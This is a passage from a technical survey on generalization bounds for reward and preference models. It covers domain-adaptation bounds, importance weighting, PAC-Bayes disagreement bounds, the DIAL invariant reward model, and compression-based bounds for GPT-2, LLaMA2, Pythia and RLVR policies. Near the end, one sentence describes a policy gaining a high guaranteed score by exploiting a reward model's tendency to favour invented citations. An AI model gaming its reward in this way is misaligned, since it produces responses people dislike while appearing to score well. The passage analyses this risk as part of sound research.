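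Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound that avoids most of this double counting. They replaced the divergence with a discrepancy distance, the largest difference between the domains in the average loss of one model measured against another. For the error rate, this equals half the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues. Let $h_S^*$ and $h_T^*$ be the best models on the source and on the target. The theorem, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) state it in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, is

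$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h,h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}(S,T) + R_T(h_T^*) + R_S(h_S^*,h_T^*).$$

In the example, the best model is the same in both domains, so the last term is zero. The trained model is wrong 20% of the time where it agrees with the best model and 80% of the time where it disagrees, so its overall error of 25% means that it disagrees on 8.3% of pairs. The bound is $8.3 + 20 = 28.3\%$ plus the discrepancy, which can be almost 22 points before the bound reaches 50% and becomes vacuous.

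To use the improved bound, the developer has to estimate how often the trained model disagrees with the best source model, which nobody has, and the last two terms still depend on target labels. The discrepancy distance also works for other losses if they are bounded and symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality. The Bradley-Terry loss does not meet these conditions, but the absolute difference between two predicted probabilities does.

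### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

The usual way to estimate the divergence is to train a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs. A developer could mix 10,000 pairs of responses from the old policy with 10,000 from the new one and see how often the classifier identifies the origin wrongly. If its error rate is $e$, the estimated divergence term is

$$\tfrac12 \hat d = 1 - 2e.$$

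A classifier that errs 10% of the time gives a term of 0.8, so with a source error of 25% the bound exceeds 100%. The term adds less than 0.1 only if the classifier errs more than 45% of the time, which is close to chance. New policies often produce recognisable patterns, such as a frequent opening phrase, that would make such a high error rate unlikely.

This estimate differs from the divergence in the theorem, which is defined by the best classifier among those that mark the inputs on which two preference models disagree. The developer has only the classifier that training happened to find. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their own estimate, from a linear classifier, is a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general. If such a classifier has a 10% error, the divergence must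 be large. A 45% error doesn't show that the divergence is small, because a better classifier might separate the domains easily.

A classifier that is more flexible than the preference models can also overestimate the divergence, because it may exploit differences that would not make any two of those models disagree. Redko and colleagues illustrate how the divergence depends on the class with two intermingled samples that a linear classifier cannot separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well. Large neural preference models form a very flexible class. Some network in that class would reverse its choices whenever the new policy's opening phrase appeared, so the phrase counts towards the divergence even if it affects neither the annotators' choices nor the trained model's.

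Sampling error adds another allowance. For samples of $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain, it is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m')+\ln(2/\delta)}{m'}},$$

where $d$ is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, $d$ is 1,601, and the developer would need about 420 million unlabelled inputs from each domain to get this term down to 5 points.

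Ben-David and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and other product types as sources. They did not try to obtain a numerical guarantee. The estimated distance to the target was by itself well above one half for books and DVDs. However, sources at a greater estimated distance produced higher error on the target, so the estimate was useful for ranking them.

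### Importance weights and the coverage coefficient

If the developer is willing to assume that the labelling function has not changed, another approach avoids λ. Let $w(z)$ be the probability of an input $z$ under the target divided by its probability under the source. Multiplying each source loss by this weight gives an average whose expected value is exactly the target risk:

$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(z)\,\ell(h,z)\big].$$

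The identity requires every input that can occur in the target to be possible in the source too. Its practical weakness is variance, since a few source comparisons with large weights can dominate the average. The coverage coefficient measures how serious this is:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(z)^2\big] = 1 + \chi^2(T\,\|\,S),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. It equals 1 when the distributions are identical and grows quickly when the target puts much of its weight on inputs that are rare in the source.

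Suppose medical questions make up 5% of the source prompts and 50% of the target prompts, and nothing else differs. Each medical comparison gets a weight of 10 and every other comparison a weight of 0.53, so $C$ is 5.26. A weighted average of 60,000 comparisons then varies about as much as an unweighted average of 11,400. If a new policy generates both responses in a pair independently, the coefficient for pairs is the square of the coefficient for single responses. For an optimised policy, even the single-response coefficient can be far larger than 5.

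The coefficient also carries reward error across. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_T\big|\hat r - r^*\big| \le \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}.$$

When $C$ is 5.26, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on the source thus limits the average error on the target to at most 0.115. Tang and colleagues' bound for RLHF uses a coefficient of this kind. The square-root form is less useful for the error rate, because the error rate under the square root includes label noise. A source error rate of 25% gives a bound of 50% on the target error rate even when $C$ is 1.

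### Average disagreement instead of the worst case

The divergence of Ben-David and colleagues depends on the worst pair of models in the class, including networks that no training run would produce. PAC-Bayes theory makes it possible to average over the posterior $Q$ instead. Suppose the developer draws two models from $Q$ and gives them the same comparison. Because there are only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. The average error is therefore half the disagreement rate $D(Q)$ plus the joint error $J(Q)$, the rate at which both are wrong. Subtracting the source version of this identity from the target version gives

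$$R_T(Q) - R_S(Q) = \tfrac12\big(D_T(Q) - D_S(Q)\big) + \big(J_T(Q) - J_S(Q)\big).$$

Pascal Germain and colleagues developed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2013 and 2016 that use average disagreement in this role. The developer can estimate the disagreement rates on old and new pairs without labels. If two models drawn from the posterior disagree on 10% of the old pairs and 16% of the new ones, this term adds half the difference, or 3 points, to the bound. If a classifier could separate old pairs from new ones perfectly, the worst-case term would be 100 points.

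The change in joint error still depends on target labels. If all the models in the posterior have learned to favour confident wrong answers, they will agree on a new policy's confident wrong answers, and the disagreement rate will stay low while the joint error rises. At the extreme, a posterior that puts all its weight on one compressed model has a disagreement rate of zero everywhere, so the estimable term contains no information about the shift.

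Germain and colleagues' 2016 version multiplies the source's joint error by a measure of the shift instead of adding a difference. In one special case, it limits the target error to

$$\tfrac12 D_T(Q) + \sqrt{C\,J_S(Q)},$$

plus a term for target cases that never occur in the source. Here $C$ compares the distributions of inputs and labels together, so it covers changes in preference too. With a source error of 25% and a disagreement rate of 10%, the joint error is 20%. The limit is then 53% even when $C$ is 1, if the disagreement rate on the target is 16%. For a cleaner task with a joint error of 2%, the same formula gives 40% at a $C$ of 5.26. Both versions also need PAC-Bayes allowances for estimating disagreement and joint error from finite samples, and the KL term in these is twice the usual size because each estimate involves two models.

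### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Suppose every pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate response. The accurate response is always the shorter one under the old policy and the longer one under the new policy. The developer has pairs from both policies but labels only for the old policy's pairs, in which annotators always picked the shorter, accurate response.

Two explanations fit these data perfectly. People may want accuracy, or they may want brevity. In either case their preferences are the same in both domains, so the covariate shift assumption holds. But the two explanations give opposite answers on every new pair. Any algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its error on the new pairs must be at least 50% in one of the two cases.

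*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves in general that if the divergence between the inputs is large, or if no model does well on both domains, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks target labels, even under covariate shift. In the example, the accuracy rule and the brevity rule agree on every old pair and disagree on every new one, so half the divergence is 1. Importance weights cannot help here because the new pairs never occur in the source. Even in less extreme cases, *Impossibility Theorems* shows that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another when the available data cannot distinguish the two.

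More unlabelled data helps only if the target is simple enough. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the domains are related and when a small class contains a perfect model for the target. The paper also describes settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled. The number of possible text inputs is extremely large, so a useful guarantee for text would need further assumptions about which inputs resemble one another.

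Many adaptation methods try to reduce the divergence by learning an invariant representation, meaning internal features whose distribution is the same in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a counterexample showing that invariance and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error. In the example of accuracy and length, suppose the representation keeps only the difference in length between the two responses. Its distribution is the same for old and new pairs, so the divergence is zero, and the rule "pick the shorter response" has no source error. But if people want accuracy, this rule gets every new pair wrong. Any rule based on length alone has error rates that add up to 100% across the two domains, so λ has risen from 0 to 1. The developer cannot detect this rise in λ, although she could have detected the original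 divergence.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, analyse a geometric version of this example. They take a predictor that makes the best use of a representation on the source and split its target loss exactly into three parts: the source loss, the effect of different labels for the same representation, and the effect of a different distribution of representations. Methods that enforce invariance control only the third part, but the failure in the example comes entirely from the difference in labels.

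Wu and colleagues also give a case in which invariance succeeds. In the example, suppose the new policy always writes two responses of equal length. A representation based on length would take a single value on the new pairs and a range of values on the old ones, so it would not be invariant. Only accuracy has the same distribution in both domains, so training for invariance will select it. This works when the distribution of the misleading feature changes between domains, which the developer usually can't be sure of in advance.

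The impossibility results do not apply to a developer who can collect some target labels. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training on a weighted mixture of source and target labels. In their approximate bound, source data stop being useful once the number of target labels exceeds $d/A^2$, where $A$ is the sum of the divergence term, its sampling allowance and λ. With $d = 1{,}601$ and $A = 0.715$, values chosen to resemble their review data, the threshold is about 3,130 labels. Beyond it, adding even unlimited source data would make the bound worse. More complex models have a higher threshold, so old comparisons remain useful for them at larger numbers of target labels.

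### DIAL and domain-invariant reward models

Wu and Choudhury (2025) applied invariant representations to preference data in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. Their method, DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language), needs labelled source comparisons and unlabelled target responses. It adds two output heads to a 2-billion-parameter language model. The reward head scores each response and is trained on the source comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The critic head estimates the Wasserstein distance between the model's internal features for source and target responses. This distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Training adjusts the critic to maximize its estimate and the language model's features to minimize the distance.

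Wu and Choudhury motivate the two losses with the bound

$$R_T(r) \le R_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S,\mu_T),$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of prompts with single responses, $K$ limits how fast the score can change as its input changes, and the error is the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. The bound has no λ because it assumes that one true reward function governs both domains.

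That assumption is not enough to remove λ. In the example of accuracy and length, people want accuracy in both domains, and a reward based only on length features would still have no source error, perfectly aligned features and a target error near 100%. The proof goes wrong when it moves from comparisons to single responses, because that step drops the information about which response wins. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the practical danger that a model could align the features of fruits and vegetables and do well on the source without learning the concept that should transfer.

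They tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer and compared it with training on source labels alone and with training on target labels.

| Source and target | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese Reddit answers | Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Formal to informal Reddit answers | Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten safety comparisons to the full dataset | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
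| Argument fragments to full essays | Rank correlation with human scores | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the language test, DIAL improved on source-only training in eight of nine combinations of topic and language, and on average it matched a model trained on target labels. These results fit the theory, but the test was favourable. Wu and Choudhury machine-translated the English examples into Korean, Thai and Chinese, apparently keeping the original labels, and the formal Reddit posts were rewritten versions of the informal ones. Preferences could therefore hardly change between source and target, which limited how far λ could rise above the noise in the labels.

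The shift was larger in the essay test, where the source labels were for fragments of 10 to 100 words and the target labels were for whole essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model trained on target labels, and a simpler method that also trained the model to generate the preferred source responses did slightly better on rank correlation. Wu and Choudhury suggest that the features of such different texts are hard to align. Good fragments and good essays may also have different qualities, which would raise λ, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

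The safety test had no distribution shift, since the ten labelled comparisons came from the same dataset as the target. The 7.5-point gain must therefore come from better generalisation from a tiny sample, which the bound's shift term does not measure.

DIAL can also help a model avoid a misleading pattern. Wu and Choudhury trained models to find the odd one out among five foods, four from one category and one from another. A model trained on lists of fruit can learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, which fails on lists of vegetables. DIAL improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of source and target categories, raising the average from 32% with source-only training to 56%. Guessing would give 20%.

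Wu and Choudhury do not compute the bound's value, so none of these experiments tests it numerically. A smaller measured distance would not by itself imply a tighter bound. If training halves the scale of all the features, the Wasserstein distance halves, but the reward head needs weights twice as large to produce the same scores, which doubles $K$. The product of $K$ and the distance, and therefore the bound, is unchanged.

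The test closest to ordinary RLHF used 227 prompts, some of which only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Wu and Choudhury trained a policy to answer or refuse as appropriate. After each pass through the prompts, they sampled new responses from the policy and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to those responses without new labels. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on a separate evaluation set. Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal, so the right behaviour was easy to check, and it did not change as the policy changed.

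## The view that compression can give large models a guarantee

A PAC-Bayes guarantee from 60,000 comparisons allows a description of only about a kilobyte, far less than a large reward model takes up. Researchers who compute bounds for large models reply that the changes made by training can be described very briefly. If the model rebuilt from that description still fits the data, the guarantee holds regardless of how many parameters the model has. Since 2023, researchers have used this argument to obtain non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters. In July 2026, it also produced such bounds for policies that learn from automatically checked answers.

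### Document-level bounds for GPT-2

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first such bounds for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained from scratch on more than 9 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of web text. Their method, SubLoRA, builds compression into training. A random seed fixes the starting weights and a projection matrix. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which the projection expands into low-rank updates to the weight matrices. Near the end of training, the method rounds these numbers to a few levels, and an arithmetic code stores the common levels in fewer bits. Anyone who has the seed can rebuild the full model from the coded list and a few settings.

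They measured the loss in bits per token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. Prediction smoothing mixes some uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which keeps the loss bounded. A larger share of guessing narrows the range of the loss but raises its average, so they tuned the share to get the best bound.

Evaluating the training loss on the whole dataset would have taken three days on eight GPUs. Lotfi and colleagues scored 10,000 randomly chosen documents instead, which took 45 minutes on one GPU, and added a term for the sampling error. At 95% confidence, that term is only about 1.2% of the loss range.

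The best bound for the 124-million-parameter version was 12.12 bits per token on new documents. LoRA without the projection gave a bound of 13.09 bits, and an ordinarily trained model of the same size gave 70.76, which is vacuous. But the compressed model had a much higher validation loss, 10.53 bits compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it often wrote ungrammatical text.

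### Counting tokens instead of documents

A dataset contains far more tokens than documents, so a bound based on the number of tokens would allow a much larger file. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to tokens, because each one depends on the text before it. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues solved this problem with martingales in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024).

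Suppose a model $h$ reads a text one token at a time. Before each token, it has an expected loss, averaged over the tokens that could come next given the text so far. The actual next token then produces an actual loss, $\ell_i(h)$. The difference between the two,

$$D_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(h)\mid x_{<i}\big] - \ell_i(h),$$

has an expected value of zero whatever came before. A running total of such differences is a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets, where the stakes may depend on earlier results but cannot produce a systematic profit. Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can stray, in the same form as Hoeffding's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all compressed models at once,

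$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(h)\mid x_{<i}\big] \le \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_i(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is now the number of tokens and $\Delta$ is the range of the loss on a token.

The left-hand side keeps every context in the data and redraws only the next token, so it does not measure the loss on fresh documents. If a document contains the words "The capital of France is", the bound covers the model's prediction after those words, but not after words that never occurred. Nearly every writer would continue with "Paris", so the redrawn token would almost always be the same, and a model that memorised the answer would do just as well on it. The bound is more informative where many continuations are possible, such as at the start of a sentence.

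Lotfi and colleagues defend the measure by showing that an approximation of it is 97.9% correlated with GPT-2 models' accuracy on other tasks. But GPT-2 comes in only four sizes, and almost any measure that improves with size would correlate well with accuracy.

The larger budget made special training unnecessary. Lotfi and colleagues used finished models whose weights had been rounded to a few bits each, a standard procedure called post-training quantisation. They applied the bound to LLaMA2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

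| Compressed model | What is redrawn | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, SubLoRA | Whole documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, quantised | Next tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters, 2 bits each | Next tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters, 2 bits each | Next tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The largest model fits the text best but has a weaker guarantee than the 7-billion-parameter model. At 2 bits per weight, its file contains about 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to the upper bound on its next-token error rate, compared with about 6 points for the smaller model.

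The martingale step could also help with preference data collected in rounds, where the responses in each round depend on labels from earlier rounds. It would bound a preference model's average error over the rounds, with each round's error measured on fresh comparisons from that round's distribution. A closer analogue of the token-level bound would hold the collected pairs fixed and redraw only the annotators' choices, so it would not cover new prompts.

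### Models that grow with their data

Developers normally enlarge the dataset along with the model. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Their bound covers the same token-level risk, this time in nats:

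$$R \le \hat R + \mathcal C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} + \sqrt{2\mathcal C} + \text{quantisation gap}, \qquad \mathcal C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, $b$ the number of bits per parameter and $V$ the vocabulary size. $\mathcal C$ is the description length per token, which stays constant when $N$ and $D$ grow together. $\Sigma$ measures how much the actual loss varies around the loss the model predicts.

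This bound improves on Azuma's inequality because the loss range multiplies $\mathcal C$ instead of $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$, which is much larger. In a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the extra terms add about 1.8 nats to the training loss. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from guessing, which is about 11 nats here.

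They computed the bound for Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. They left out the largest version, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantise properly. Among the others, larger models had better bounds, less loss variation and smaller quantisation gaps. The two largest extra terms, $\mathcal C \ln V$ and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$, did not shrink with size when the number of bits per parameter was fixed.

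Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs without counting its parameters. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the next piece of text using the current model, both train on it, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the text and the trained model. The total bits sent, minus the bits needed to encode the text with the final model, give an estimate of the information in the model. This equals the area between the training-loss curve and its final level. In the Pythia models, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the amount per token fell as models and data grew. The resulting bounds were weaker than those from quantisation at the sizes tested, though an extrapolation suggests they would become stronger above about 20 billion parameters.

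Other measures of complexity have so far given weaker results. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) uses a dictionary of features inside the model and reports an upper bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small, compared with 15.62 bits for guessing.

Preference models have much less data per parameter than Finzi and colleagues' models, which have one parameter for every 20 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on 60,000 comparisons has about 67,000 parameters for every comparison. A guarantee therefore has to depend on compressing the fine-tuning update, with the pretrained model taken as given.

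### Rewards that a program can check

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this approach to a policy in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. The reward is typically 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so the average reward is the policy's accuracy.

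The usual compression bound doesn't apply directly, because the policy samples its responses. A reward model gives the same comparison the same scores every time, but a policy may solve a maths problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its expected reward on a prompt is an average over all the texts it could write, and there are far too many to enumerate. Sampling some responses doesn't immediately solve the problem, because each candidate policy would generate them from a different distribution. The PAC-Bayes proof requires a dataset drawn from a fixed distribution, on which every candidate has a definite score.

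The Gumbel-max construction separates the randomness from the model. At each step, the policy assigns a raw score $\ell^{(v)}$, called a logit, to every token $v$ in the vocabulary. One draws an independent noise value $\xi^{(v)}$ for each token from a standard Gumbel distribution and picks the token

$$y = \arg\max_v\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\ell^{(v)} + \xi^{(v)}\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. This picks each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it.

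Suppose the policy must choose between "yes" and "no" at a temperature of 1, and the logit for "yes" is 0.85 higher. "Yes" wins unless the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by more than 0.85. The difference between two independent Gumbel values follows a logistic distribution, so this happens 30% of the time, and "yes" has a probability of 70%. (The calculation is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with logits in place of rewards.)

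The noise has the same distribution for every policy, so we can treat all of it as drawn in advance. Each record then consists of a prompt and a table of noise, and the response is a fixed function of the record and the policy. Every candidate policy therefore has a definite reward on each record, as the proof requires.

Zhu and colleagues then apply the compression argument twice. The first application limits the difference between expected reward on new prompts and on the $m$ training prompts, which they call the extrinsic error. The second limits the difference between expected reward on the training prompts and average reward over $n$ sampled responses to each, the intrinsic error. Each gets half of the allowed failure probability. For rewards between 0 and 1, adding the two penalties gives

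$$R(h) \ge \hat R(h) - \Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln 2 + 2\ln C(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $R$ is now a reward, so the bound is a lower limit, and $C(h)$ is the number of bits in the compressed update. With 64 responses per prompt, the intrinsic penalty is one eighth of the extrinsic one. A further step lets the developer estimate $\hat R$ from a random subset of prompts. With 4,096 prompts, this costs about 2.2 points at 95% confidence, regardless of the model's size.

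### The teacher, the student and a file of under a kilobyte

The bound depends on the final model's training reward and description length, but not on how the developer found the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a large adapter to explore during training, then compressed the result. Their base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters.

They first trained a teacher by RLVR, using a LoRA adapter of rank 64, and then trained a much smaller adapter, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student generates its own responses, and training moves its probabilities at each token closer to the teacher's. This token-by-token comparison provides far more information than a single reward at the end of a response. On the maths tasks, distillation produced training rewards about 10% higher on average than direct RLVR with the same number of steps.

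The student uses TinyLoRA, which reduces the update to a weight matrix to a handful of numbers. A truncated singular value decomposition, $W_0 \approx U\Sigma V^{\top}$, first finds the main input and output directions of the pretrained matrix. The update is

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top},$$

where the $P_i$ are random matrices generated from a fixed seed. Training changes only the coefficients $v_i$. Zhu and colleagues used 16 coefficients in each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 numbers in total.

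Finally, they rounded these numbers to five levels and compressed them with an arithmetic code. The file also records the values of the five levels and the number of levels, which they chose from ten options. The four files, one for each domain, range from 3,426 to 7,987 bits, or 428 to 998 bytes.

Readers can calculate the penalties by putting the published file lengths and prompt counts into the formula. The last column includes the 2.2 points for evaluating only 4,096 prompts.

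| Domain | Training prompts | File size, bytes | Extrinsic penalty, points | Intrinsic penalty, points | Total penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 966 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 428 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 464 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL (database queries) | 2,544,390 | 998 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

These totals agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the students' training accuracy and their guaranteed accuracy. In their own breakdown, the extrinsic penalty is 7 to 8 points in every domain except Text-to-SQL, but that range fits the file lengths only for mathematics. They attribute a further loss of 6 to 11 points to distillation and quantisation in those three domains. Overall, the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

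The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Beating the base model is a much stricter test than beating random guessing, because it shows that training improved accuracy on new prompts.

Both distillation and TinyLoRA were necessary. Without distillation, the bound fell by 15% on average. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds at every quantisation level. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, rank-1 LoRA gave bounds slightly above random guessing but below that model's accuracy before training. A blog post about the work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, adds that one-bit quantisation destroyed too much of the adapter's ability in every variant, while finer quantisation lengthened the file faster than it improved accuracy.

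The experiment's results are less impressive than they first appear. The largest improvement was in Text-to-SQL, where the base model's accuracy was 4% and the student's was 64%, according to an appendix. The task requires strict output formatting, so part of this improvement probably came from learning the format, which takes few bits to describe.

The Text-to-SQL prompts are also not independent if the guarantee is meant to cover new databases, because the 2.5 million queries concern only 16,583 databases. Counting each database as one record raises the extrinsic penalty from 3.3 points to about 41.

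The third concern is that the prior may depend on the data. Many of the problems come from public datasets older than Qwen3.5, so its pretrained weights may already contain some of the answers. Zhu and colleagues do not list this among their limitations, though they acknowledge that the guarantee applies only when prompts in use come from the training distribution, and that nobody has shown the necessary compression for much larger models.

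### From checked answers to human preferences

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published non-vacuous bound for a large preference model. Liu and colleagues, whose theorem has no computed value, argue that an ordinary reward model has a fixed KL divergence that training cannot reduce. TinyLoRA's results suggest otherwise, since a developer can shorten the description by choosing a smaller adapter.

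Preference models are easier to certify than policies in one respect. Their scores involve no sampling, so they need neither the Gumbel-max construction nor the intrinsic penalty. The difficulty is the small amount of data. With 60,000 independent comparisons, roughly a tenth of the data in most of the RLVR domains, an update of 428 bytes would add 14 points to the training error and one of 998 bytes would add 22. If such a small student could reach a training error of 25%, its true error would be guaranteed to be below 39% with the smaller update or 47% with the larger, both slightly better than guessing. If the comparisons came from 10,000 prompts with six pairs each, even the smaller update would add 35 points and make the bound vacuous.

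Finzi and colleagues' estimate of absorbed information gives another reason to think a short description might exist. Suppose a developer trains a reward model in a single pass over 60,000 comparisons, and the loss averages 0.03 nats above its final level. The area between the loss curve and its final level is then 1,800 nats, which would correspond to a gap of about 12 points. This estimate is only a heuristic that can understate the information in the model, and it doesn't produce the compressed file required for a guarantee.

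Compression cannot solve the separate problem of noisy labels. A preference model cannot reach 100% accuracy when annotators disagree, whereas a maths policy could in principle. The bound for a preference model therefore adds its penalty to an already substantial error.

The lack of an automatic checker matters most for policies. Zhu and colleagues used one to check 64 responses to each of 4,096 prompts, or about 262,000 per domain. Doing this with human judgments would require more labels than many preference datasets contain. A developer could use a reward model as the checker, and the theorem would still hold, because it applies to any fixed, bounded reward function. The PAC-Bayes lemmas that Tang and colleagues use for RLHF also take the reward function as given. But with a reward model as the checker, the guarantee would apply to the learned score. A policy that had learned to exploit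 the reward model's tendency to score invented citations highly could have a high guaranteed score and still write responses that people dislike.

A preference model whose only trained part is a prompt may be the easiest to certify. A developer can prompt a language model to compare two responses, choosing the wording that best predicts annotators' choices. A 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 541 nats to describe if all tokens are equally likely. With 60,000 comparisons, that is small enough to add only about 7 percentage points to the error bound.

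*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) is about tightening such bounds for small datasets with more informative priors. For example, a prior that favours natural-sounding text might need only 3 nats per token, or 150 in total. With 5,000 comparisons, that would reduce the penalty from 23 points to 13.

### The compressed student and the deployed model

The main objection to this work is that the guarantee applies to the compressed model, while developers may want to deploy the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) makes this point about the LLaMA2 results, which cover 2-bit versions and may not hold for the models that Meta released.

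Zhu and colleagues propose deploying the student. In what they call "verified specialization", a company trains a model for one task on its own data, compresses it, and obtains a lower limit on its accuracy before using it. This answers the objection for a developer who can accept losing 3% to 16% of the teacher's accuracy, but not for one who needs the best available model or a model that handles many kinds of task.

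Another answer is to measure how often the original and compressed models disagree. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a step familiar from domain-adaptation bounds to show that the original's error rate is at most the compressed model's error rate plus their rate of disagreement. Estimating that rate requires only fresh unlabeled inputs from the same distribution, and a standard binomial bound covers the sampling error.

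Bazinet and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The original network had a test error of 5.84%. A compressed network had a guaranteed error below 20.15%, and adding the disagreement between the two networks gave a limit of 35.06% for the original. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. But they had first trained the compressed network on half of the data, and the part that the bound counted, about 30 bytes, improved it only marginally, if at all. Most of the guarantee therefore came from checking an already trained network on the other half of the data.

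They also obtained non-vacuous limits for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, another small language model, on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The compressed versions had updates of about 2 kilobytes. They separately measured how often full models disagreed with versions quantised to 4 bits per weight. The best of these limited the difference in error rates to about 2 points. This partly answers the objection about quantised models, because a developer can check directly how much the rounding matters, at least for a two-way choice.

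The same method would work for preference models, and unlabelled pairs are easy to get because a policy can generate them. But realistic guarantees are already close to 50%. If a compressed student is guaranteed an error below 39%, the guarantee for the full reward model becomes vacuous once the two disagree on 11% of pairs. A full model that is much more accurate than its student must disagree with it often, so the guarantees are weakest for the models that gain most from their size.

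## The view that bounds are for locating error and planning feedback

Even when compression works well, a guarantee for a large preference model ends up close to 50% error, so some researchers instead use bounds to locate error and plan what feedback to collect. A bound is usually a sum of terms, each of which depends on something a developer can change, such as the number of prompts or the source of the comparisons. If the terms rank the sources of error correctly, the developer learns what to improve first, even when the total is too large to guarantee anything useful. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) considers most classical bounds too loose to be practical for deep networks, but derives its own bound to decide which responses annotators should compare.

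This approach is weak because an upper bound limits how large an error can be but does not measure its actual size. If one term is loose by a factor of ten and another is exact, comparing them can misidentify the larger source of error.

### Sampling, reward shift and clipping

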